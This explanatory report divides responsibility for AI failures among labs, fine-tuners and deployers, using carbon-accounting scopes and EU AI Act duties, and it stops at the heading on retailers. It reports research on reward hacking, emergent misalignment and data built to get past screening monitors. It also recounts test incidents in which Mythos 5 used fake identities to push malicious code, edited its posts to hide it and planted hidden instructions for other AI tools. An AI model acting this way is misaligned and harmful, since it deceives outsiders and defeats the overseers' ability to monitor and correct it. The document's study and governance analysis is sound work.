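# Dividing responsibility for AI model failures among model providers, fine-tuners and deployers

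## Who is in the AI value chain, and what do Scopes 1, 2 and 3 measure?

An AI value chain is the set of companies that supply, train, adapt, host, sell and use an AI model or a product built on it. A business that wants software to answer customers or sort job applications often buys it from a specialist firm, which has often built it on a model from a much larger company. A model failure, meaning harmful behaviour that the model's makers or users did not intend, may start in the original training, the specialist's changes, the business's use of the product, or a combination of these. Lawmakers, courts and the companies are still working out who should have to prevent such failures and who should pay when they happen.

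Companies have faced a similar problem with greenhouse gases. A carmaker does not run the steelworks that supply it or drive the cars it sells, but its choices affect the emissions of both. Corporate carbon accounting deals with this by sorting emissions into three "scopes", and more than twenty years of use have shown where that sorting causes problems.

### From the lab to the job applicant

Suppose a lab trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A recruitment-software company trains the model further on its own data and sells the result under its own name as a tool that ranks job applicants. A retailer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. The lab is the model provider. The recruitment-software company is both a fine-tuner, because it has changed someone else's model, and a system provider, because it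 puts a finished product on the market. The retailer is the deployer. The EU's AI Act attaches legal duties to roles like these, with its own definitions. The applicant at the end of the chain had no part in producing the ranking and may not know it exists.

Real chains have more links. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, list data providers, compute providers, model developers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers, so even the lab is somebody's customer. Several companies may also adapt the same model, one after another or side by side, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the adapting company in the middle and "user" for a firm like the retailer, which can confuse anyone who comes to their paper from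 the AI Act.)

The lab controls the first step, training. In the method Wang and colleagues describe, the lab hides words in a very large body of text and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well. To do that, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which is then useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Further training can teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The lab chooses the data, methods and tests. It also decides whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or keep them on its own machines and sell access.

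Fine-tuning means training a working model further on a smaller, narrower set of data. The recruitment-software company might use old applications together with human recruiters' verdicts on them. By choosing the applications, it also chooses whose past judgements the model will learn to copy. Wang and colleagues stress that the fine-tuner can do its work without knowing how the lab built the model, and that the lab need not know that anyone is fine-tuning it, or why. The lab can restrict what customers change if the fine-tuning runs on its own service, but it has much less control once it has published the weights.

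A system prompt is a set of instructions that the recruitment-software company writes and places before every request. For example, it might instruct the model to rank people for shop-floor work and disregard their names and ages. It changes what the model does without changing the weights. The retailer may be able to add requirements for a particular job.

Tool access is permission for the model to act on other software. Without it, a ranking model only produces a list, and a person at the retailer decides what to do with it, though Reed and colleagues warn that this person may slip into approving whatever is recommended. With access to the retailer's email and calendar, the same model can reject some applicants and book interviews with others. The recruitment-software company decides which tools the product can use, and the retailer decides which of them to switch on and whether anyone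 checks the model's decisions before they take effect.

Hosting means running the model on servers so that others can send it requests. The host may be the lab, a cloud company, or the recruitment-software company if it has downloaded the weights. The host can usually log what passes through the model, filter requests and shut the service down.

These steps give rise to a distinction between model and system that much of the regulation relies on. The *model* is the set of trained weights. The *system* is what the retailer buys, which consists of the fine-tuned model, its prompt, its tools, its screens and any checks around it. The lab can test its model before release and still learn little about how the ranking tool will treat applicants, because fine-tuning and prompting can change behaviour a great deal even when the task looks the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing a model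 on its own cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these arise from the combination of the model and its use.

Older hiring software had little or none of this gap. Its developer built it for one task, often working closely with the customer, and both could foresee roughly what might go wrong. With a general-purpose model, that knowledge is split among several companies. According to Reed and colleagues, the lab knows its model's weaknesses but not how people will use it; the company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable, though its changes shape the setting in which harm occurs; and the firm that deploys the product understands the use best but may never have heard of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the deployer can remain unaware of the risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons.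 A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise from the interaction between two companies' work, so they appear only once the product is running.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) find the same difficulty for fine-tuners in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A company that modifies a model may lack the access or information to spot the risks of its changes, and the lab is unlikely to predict every change that customers will make.

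### What "responsibility" can mean

People who argue over which of these companies is "responsible" often mean different things by the word. Suppose the tool ranks applicants with employment gaps far too low, so parents returning to work rarely get an interview.

One meaning is a duty to act beforehand. The recruitment-software company might have a duty to test the tool on applications with such gaps before selling it, and the retailer a duty to have someone check the rankings. A company that skips the test has broken its duty even if, by luck, no applicant is harmed.

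Another is a duty to report what the company knows. The lab might have to warn its customers about a known weakness, or the retailer might have to tell its supplier or a regulator about the strange rankings. A company can have this duty even if it has done nothing wrong, since it only has to share information.

The third is liability, an obligation to compensate the applicant after the harm, which can fall even on a company that tested carefully. According to Wang and colleagues, product liability law holds every company in the chain of sale liable to the injured person and leaves those companies to settle who finally pays.

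Williams and colleagues describe separate options for policymakers dealing with companies that modify models. Policymakers could require these companies to test the modified model for dangerous new capabilities, require them to report risks and incidents, or add no new regulation and clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, already applies to them. A legislature could adopt any one of these without the others, but they do affect one another. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine that fails generally depends on what its owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took, so a court may decide a claim for damages based on a record of tests done years earlier.

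### Greenhouse-gas accounting and its scopes

A greenhouse-gas inventory lists the emissions connected with one company in one year, in tonnes. The usual rules for drawing one up come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership launched in 1998 by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. Its Corporate Standard appeared in 2001. A supplement on value chains, the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, followed in 2011 after a three-year process in which 34 companies tested a draft.

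Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, which come from sources it owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain. Condon (2023), in *What's Scope 3 Good For?*, illustrates the three scopes with the American retailer Target. Its Scope 1 emissions come from the gas that heats its buildings and the fuel in its delivery vehicles. Its Scope 2 emissions come from generating the power for its shop lights. Its Scope 3 emissions include those from the factory that made the shoes it sells and from the petrol a customer burns on the way to buy them.

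According to the standard, a company has *control* over its direct emissions and *influence* over its indirect ones. Companies have some choice in where they draw this line. Under one permitted method, a company counts the emissions of whatever it operates, and under another it counts emissions according to its share of ownership. A leased building that the company runs but does not own falls in Scope 1 under the first method and in Scope 3 under the second. The Protocol is also revising its Scope 2 standard, and the new version is expected in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

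To keep Scope 3 manageable, the standard divides it into 15 categories, grouped by which way the money goes. Eight are upstream and mostly concern things the company pays for: purchased goods and services, capital goods such as machinery and vehicles, the production of fuel and energy, inbound transport, waste, business travel, employee commuting, and assets leased from others. Seven are downstream and mostly concern what the company sells or finances: outbound transport, the processing of its products by other manufacturers, the use of those products, their disposal, assets leased to others, franchises, and investments.

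### One car in three sets of books

The following example uses invented figures and counts only four emissions. A steelmaker burns coal to make the steel for one car and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A carmaker shapes the steel in a plant that burns gas, emitting 1 tonne. Generating the plant's electricity emits another tonne at a power station. A self-employed courier then drives the car for ten years and emits 30 tonnes by burning petrol. Unlike private motorists, the courier keeps an emissions inventory.

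| Emission | Tonnes | Steelmaker's books | Carmaker's books | Driver's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal burned to make the steel | 2 | Scope 1 | Scope 3, purchased goods | Scope 3, capital goods |
| Gas burned in the car plant | 1 | Scope 3, processing of sold products | Scope 1 | Scope 3, capital goods |
| Electricity for the car plant | 1 | Scope 3, processing of sold products | Scope 2 | Scope 3, capital goods |
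| Petrol burned in driving | 30 | Not counted | Scope 3, use of sold products | Scope 1 |
| Total in each set of books | 34 emitted | 4 | 34 | 34 |

Actual emissions total 34 tonnes: 2 from the steelmaker, 1 from the carmaker, 30 from the driver and 1 from the power station. The three sets of accounts, however, add up to 72. The standard defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that no two companies report the same emission in Scope 1, or the same emission in Scope 2. All the repetition comes from including other companies' emissions in Scopes 2 and 3. The standard deliberately allows this and warns against adding up Scope 3 figures across companies to find a region's total. Whether the repetition is a fault is disputed.

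The timing also differs. The carmaker enters all 30 tonnes from petrol in the year it sells the car, while the driver enters about 3 tonnes a year as the petrol burns. A large part of the carmaker's inventory is therefore an estimate of what buyers will do over their cars' expected lives.

The steelmaker's entry for driving is blank because the maker of an intermediate product, one that goes into other products, counts the emissions from that product in use, and steel burns no fuel. The engine's maker would have to count the engine's share. If an intermediate product has many possible uses and its maker cannot reasonably estimate the resulting emissions, the standard lets the maker leave out the downstream categories if it discloses and explains the omission. A lab that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers is in much the same position, because it cannot estimate the harm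 that will result from their uses.

### Why Scope 3 exists

Every tonne in one company's Scope 3 is also in somebody else's Scope 1, so there would be less need for Scope 3 if every emitter published an honest inventory. The Protocol's designers knew this would not happen. *Scope 3* (2024), an article from the consultancy Green Strategies critical of the present rules, describes the category as a work-around that assigned the "orphaned" emissions of companies that didn't report to some company that did. Outsourcing was another reason for creating Scope 3. A brand that closes its factories and buys from contractors will see its Scope 1 fall sharply while its products cause as much pollution as before. Condon makes a related point to investors, that the scopes follow the fairly arbitrary boundaries of firms and that a company does not get rid of a risk by moving a dirty process to a supplier.

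Companies can also use Scope 3 to see where they have influence. The furniture retailer IKEA estimated that emissions from the appliances and lamps it had sold were about 6 million tonnes, compared with about 800,000 tonnes for its own Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in 2010. IKEA chooses what to stock, though not how long customers leave the lights on, and it set a target for its products to be on average 50 per cent more efficient by 2015 than those on the market in 2008.

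The standard only requires disclosure. Under the Corporate Standard, companies must report Scopes 1 and 2 and may report Scope 3. A company that also adopts the Scope 3 Standard must cover all of Scope 3 and justify any omission. Some governments have made parts of this compulsory. The Green Strategies article reported in April 2024 that the EU had adopted mandatory Scope 3 disclosure, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission had dropped it from its climate rule after strong objections. Even where disclosure is compulsory, a carmaker that reports 30 tonnes for its customer's petrol does not thereby owe anyone damages for those emissions or have to stop the customer driving. The standard's designers expected publication to lead companies to cut emissions by exposing them to pressure from investors, customers and campaigners. The article argues that there is little evidence of this happening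 for Scope 3, and that companies spend money on estimates that could have gone on cutting emissions.

In the terms of the recruitment example, Scope 3 is a duty to report. It imposes no liability and requires no action beforehand except collecting the numbers. Companies have not always understood it this way. Condon describes corporations bristling at being held "responsible" for emissions they do not control. Their reaction is natural if the word means blame or payment, but puzzling if it only means that they have to report those emissions.

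The objection has more force for AI, where duties and damages are at stake. The lab cannot see the retailer's shortlist, but it shaped the model that produced the list and chose what to tell its customers about the model's weaknesses. The retailer could have bought a different tool or paid someone to read the rejected applications, even though it cannot retrain the model. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole regulatory burden on any one company would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. But if each company could avoid liability for that reason, the applicant would have nobody to hold responsible. The question of what a company owes for effects it influences but does not control therefore arises in both carbon accounting and AI governance.

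## At which link in the chain do model failures start?

Researchers have documented failures that began in a lab's training, in a fine-tuner's data and in a deployer's set-up. The best-documented cases involved at least two of these. Most of the evidence comes from labs, academics and government testers. Businesses seldom publish investigations when their ranking tools go wrong, so the published evidence includes a lot about dramatic misbehaviour by powerful models and very little about skewed shortlists.

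### What every customer inherits

Labs use reinforcement learning for much of their later training. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Sometimes the model learns to fool the check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In tests it also cooperated with malicious users and, in about 12 per cent of trials, tried to sabotage code for detecting this kind of cheating.

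Ordinary safety training, done through chat, fixed the model's behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. A customer who tried it out in conversation would have found little wrong, but would have had a problem, created entirely upstream, after giving it tools. The experiment cannot show how often this happens, since the researchers supplied the tricks themselves. The remedies they found were changes to the training, which only the lab could make.

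Released models have milder versions of the problem. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but reported that the model sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles to a task. Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. One outside partner had built all four tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but it had connected them to the open internet through a configuration mistake.

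The partner mistakenly gave the models a route to real systems, and its instructions misled them about where they were, which explains part of what happened. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis found that the reasoning of one of the models, Mythos 5, was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. The analysis also found similar problems in other Claude models, which makes it hard to blame them on any one customer.

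### What a fine-tuner can break without meaning to

A fine-tuner can make a sound model less safe, even with harmless training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of ordinary questions and helpful answers, and compared the models' responses to 330 harmful requests before and after. With one of these datasets, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Even a very small amount of deliberately harmful data did far more damage.

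They suggested that a model partly forgets its safety training when it learns something new, and that training for helpfulness makes it less likely to refuse. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the harm but didn't fully undo it. The models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but how the failure came about still matters for dividing responsibility. The fine-tuner's training caused the change, and it could do so because the lab's safeguards wore off so easily. The lab was also much better placed than the fine-tuner to foresee this.

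Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on narrow data can cause broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

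In the control conditions, training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same flawed code had little or no such effect when the user's request explained that it was for a class on computer security. The two sets of flawed code differed only in the stated purpose, so checking the answers alone could not have shown which set was harmful. In another version, the researchers included the flaws only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model behaved normally unless a question contained the phrase, so a fine-tuner who tested it without the phrase would have found no problem.

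The result depended on the model as well as the data. After the same training, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba gave misaligned answers about 5 per cent of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini hardly ever did. So the labs' choices affected how much harm the fine-tuner's data could do.

Later work has found the effect to be common and fairly easy to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with only half a billion parameters. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that being harmful in general is simpler and more stable for a model to learn than being harmful only in medical advice. OpenAI's *Persona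 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced the behaviour to a pattern inside the model that resembles a villainous character, and found that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour.

This kind of fine-tuning needs little computing power, the measure EU guidance uses to decide when a fine-tuner takes on a model provider's duties. A small firm with a modest data set can change a model's general behaviour, and probably won't notice if it tests only the task it cares about.

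### Data that pass inspection

An obvious precaution is to screen training data before using them. Two studies from late 2026 found weaknesses in it.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, after enough tries, succeeded, mostly by presenting the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play. The researchers describe the test as deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An attacker without access to the monitor would find this harder. The study also does not show how often innocent data would pass screening and do harm. Still, a data supplier's statement that its product "passed screening" is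 weaker evidence than it sounds.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an odder result that is directly relevant to failures no single company causes. The experiments used small open-weight models, and the first tested a harmless trait, answering in German. A model instructed to use only German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but such lists can carry a trait from one model to another if both started from the same weights. A second copy of the model, trained only on Michael's lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added many clean lists, which the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and still answered everyone else in English.

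Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose the trained copy can link German to the task (writing number lists) with weight *a* and to the name Michael with weight *b*. The task and the name always occur together in Michael's lists, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 fit the data. Training tends to put the weight on the task, so the German doesn't appear when someone asks for a story. The clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the trait, which forces *a* towards zero. Then *b* must be about 1, and the name alone triggers the German.

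The same thing happened with a harmful trait. A model trained on examples of reward hacking, with a prompt that openly asked for it, gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7 per cent of the time, about the same as before training. When the training data also included clean examples, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under an ordinary prompt didn't change, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

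Suppose the recruitment-software company from the earlier example buys records from a data supplier and adds a much larger set of its own. The supplier could train a model on its records alone and find nothing wrong, and the company's own records could be harmless. Only the combination would create the hidden behaviour, so neither company would find it by testing separately. In the experiments, the researchers planted the bad data deliberately, and the effect depended on a feature that all the bad examples shared and the clean ones lacked. The same could conceivably happen by accident, since a batch of odd records from one office may well all carry that office's name.

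### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In each run, an agent had to break into a simulated network, for example to find protected data. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models at the centre of the incident. AISI wrote the task, chose the tools and ran the agents, so it had the roles of both the software company and the retailer in the recruitment example.

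According to UK AISI's August *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might pick them up. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

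AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It had, however, done several things that made the behaviour possible:

- It gave the agents access to the open internet on purpose, so that they could download tools.
- It switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Labs let trusted testers do this, so AISI did not make that choice alone.
- It gave no specific instruction to stay off outside systems or avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed one.
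- In some runs a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.
- It had no live monitoring designed for the test. General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It also pointed out that the faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

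Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. It notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. But Anthropic did not attribute the conduct entirely to the set-up, and called it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI admitted weaknesses in its test and Anthropic admitted a fault in its model, but companies and testers can't be relied on to be this candid when money is at stake.

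The two accounts' numbers are consistent. If nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's and one was GPT-5.6 Sol's, the other five models had no such incident in their 44 combined runs. Mythos 5's nine are about one in five of its runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. AISI says that most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained activity, and that one agent left accounts and instructions online which later agents found and used. Part of the total is therefore due to AISI running agents that could affect one another.

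Both the model and the set-up were necessary for this failure. Without internet access, the same model could have attacked only simulated people, and a different model with internet access would probably have done nothing worse than download some tools. AISI could have fixed the set-up in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic would have had to retrain the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI accepts that whoever runs an agent needs a test environment that prevents harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

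AISI's report in August found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but at least one milder case has occurred there. Anthropic (2026), in a summary of its research on misbehaving agents, describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to the widely used matplotlib library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. Whoever set the agent running had given it the means to publish, and apparently nobody checked the article first.

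### Tracing a failure back to a link

Investigators can replay a failure, changing one thing at a time. For the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took the record of the worst run and cut it off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. When a long-running agent's record grows too long, the model summarises its progress in working notes. The researchers edited these notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

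After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change. With 16 additions it still continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. Only when the researchers also put in a section telling it not to attack did most of the attacks stop, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25. If AISI had given such an instruction in July, it might well have prevented the incident, though it could not have relied on it. (The researchers note that a deployer would normally put such a rule in its main instructions, where it may carry more weight than in a set of notes.)

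The notes contributed to the attacks in the original run. They referred to real people as "personas", so the model later read a wrong idea as established fact. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms before their replays, but the attacks continued, so misleading notes alone are unlikely to explain them.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model argued in 90 per cent of its responses that the maintainer was a planted character because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants. This was poor evidence, since many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue the task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the lab's training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they say they would need details of the training to be confident.

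Another method is to keep the set-up fixed and change the model. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges and tested eight models on them, including Mythos and Opus from Anthropic and GPT models from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
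| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models faced the same challenges, so differences this large must come mostly from the models, and so from the labs. But the last column shows why a low score may not mean that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, and the main reason it gave was that something blocked it. A deployer that removed the obstacle might find that the model was less safe than its record suggested.

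The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models considered it much more often, which may have made them behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the change. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent, by contrast, may be higher than it would be in a real network, because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning invented results.

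For a fine-tuned product, the equivalent experiment compares the model's versions at each stage of the chain. In the recruitment example, an investigator could take real applications, make copies without the employment gaps, and run both sets through the lab's original model, the fine-tuned model and the finished tool. If the original model treats the pairs alike and the fine-tuned model does not, fine-tuning introduced the difference. If the difference appears only in the finished tool, the prompt or the retailer's settings are the likely source. This test is easy to run if the lab still offers the original version and somebody recorded which version the product used.

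Even a careful experiment cannot always show how to divide the blame. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the bad data alone produced the trait in 0 per cent of answers, the clean data alone in 0 per cent, and the mixture in 72 per cent. If company A had supplied one dataset and company B the other, removing either company's data would have prevented the failure. Any percentage split of the blame would therefore have to be based on something other than the experiment.

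Both methods depend on records, and each company holds different ones. The lab has its training data and earlier versions of the model. The fine-tuner has its own data and settings. Whoever hosts the model may have logs of its inputs and outputs, and the deployer knows which tools were on and what happened to the people affected. Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how easily even a well-equipped company can miss one. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no other cases of similar severity.

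Logs may not be enough if the monitor relies on the model's own account of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have raised no alarm because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. AISI's investigators could get further than most because they saw the models' full reasoning and had terms with Anthropic for sharing unredacted transcripts. For its four earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. A retailer that finds parents missing from its shortlists would first have to ask its software supplier which model the tool runs on.

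## What does the EU AI Act require of each company?

The EU's AI Act gives each company in the chain its own duties, most of which concern what it must do before anything goes wrong. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it and postponed the duties that matter most for the recruitment tool.

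The Act calls both the lab and the recruitment-software company providers, and the retailer a deployer. Under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a company can be a provider even if it had someone else develop the model or system, as long as it puts the result on the market under its own name. A lab in California has the same duties as one in Paris if it supplies customers in the EU. Under Article 25, a company can also take on a system provider's duties by changing a system or its purpose.

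### The lab

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under Article 53, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* from the consolidated text of July 2026. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show regulators the documentation on request. It must give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

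These are mainly duties to keep records and share information. A lab whose model marks down parents could comply with all four if it described the model accurately. Article 53 also requires the lab to give this information only to companies that build systems, not to the retailer. A lab that publishes its weights and other key details under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

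Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Article 55 also requires the lab to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The lab must report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The risks it must assess include those arising from the model's use, so it must consider more than what happens on its own servers.

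Article 55 does not say how a lab should do all this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A lab can rely on the Code to show that it complies until formal European standards exist, and a lab that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The Omnibus notes that following the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance, so a lab that signs could still be found non-compliant.

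The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A lab that signs it must write down how it will assess such risks and which levels of risk it will not accept, then keep checking after release. The lab is also asked to consider, as far as it reasonably can, the software that others may build around the model. This matters for fine-tuning and tools because a lab can hardly call either unforeseeable. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards, and developers can be expected to give agents internet access, as UK AISI did in July.

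But the chapter concentrates on four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A lab must also consider whether its model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights, but it would probably not have to test how the model ranks job applicants with employment gaps. The Code is much better suited to the failures in UK AISI's tests than to a skewed hiring shortlist.

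Commitment 8 of the Code divides responsibility within the lab. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and offers a checklist for applying it. A lab must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, a senior body oversees how risk is handled, the managers in charge of the work own its risks, other staff help and monitor those managers, and someone such as an internal auditor checks that the arrangement works. The lab must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Act has no equivalent for the whole chain, so no company has the job of overseeing how the lab, the software company and the retailer manage a risk between them.

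### The recruitment-software company

The Act's heaviest duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. A company can treat a system on the high-risk list as an exception if it concludes and documents that the system poses no significant risk. But the Act doesn't allow this for systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants by their work histories almost certainly profiles them.

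Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* sets out what the product must do. Under Article 9, the company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the tool, the company must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. For example, it could set a limit on how far a two-year employment gap may lower an applicant's position, then test the tool on several thousand pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap. The Act does not specify this limit.

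Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Its old job applications, which include recruiters' decisions, are an obvious place to look. If those recruiters marked applicants down for time spent caring for small children, the company should find and correct the pattern before training the model. The Omnibus lets the company use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose if it protects the data and has no other way to find the bias.

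The article allows data sets to meet its quality criteria individually or in combination. In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, training on two data sets together produced a hidden behaviour that neither produced alone. This suggests that a careful company should train on the combination and test the resulting model.

Other requirements concern the design of the product:

- The tool must record events automatically, so that someone can later trace what it did (Article 12).
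- It must come with instructions that explain its accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm (Article 13).
- A person must be able to understand its output, overrule it and stop it. The design should also help that person resist the habit of approving whatever the tool recommends (Article 14).
- It must be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes defences against people who tamper with training data or with a pre-trained model (Article 15).

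The company must also run a quality management system, write technical documentation, and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets these requirements. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. For recruitment tools, the company does the assessment itself, without an outside body, so until an authority asks questions, the evidence of compliance comes from the company. Smaller companies can use simplified forms for some of this paperwork.

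Article 72 requires the company to collect and review information on how the tool works in use after the sale, so that it can fix problems. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this, including a template. The company must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Rankings that unlawfully disadvantage women could therefore count, even though nobody is physically hurt.

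### The retailer

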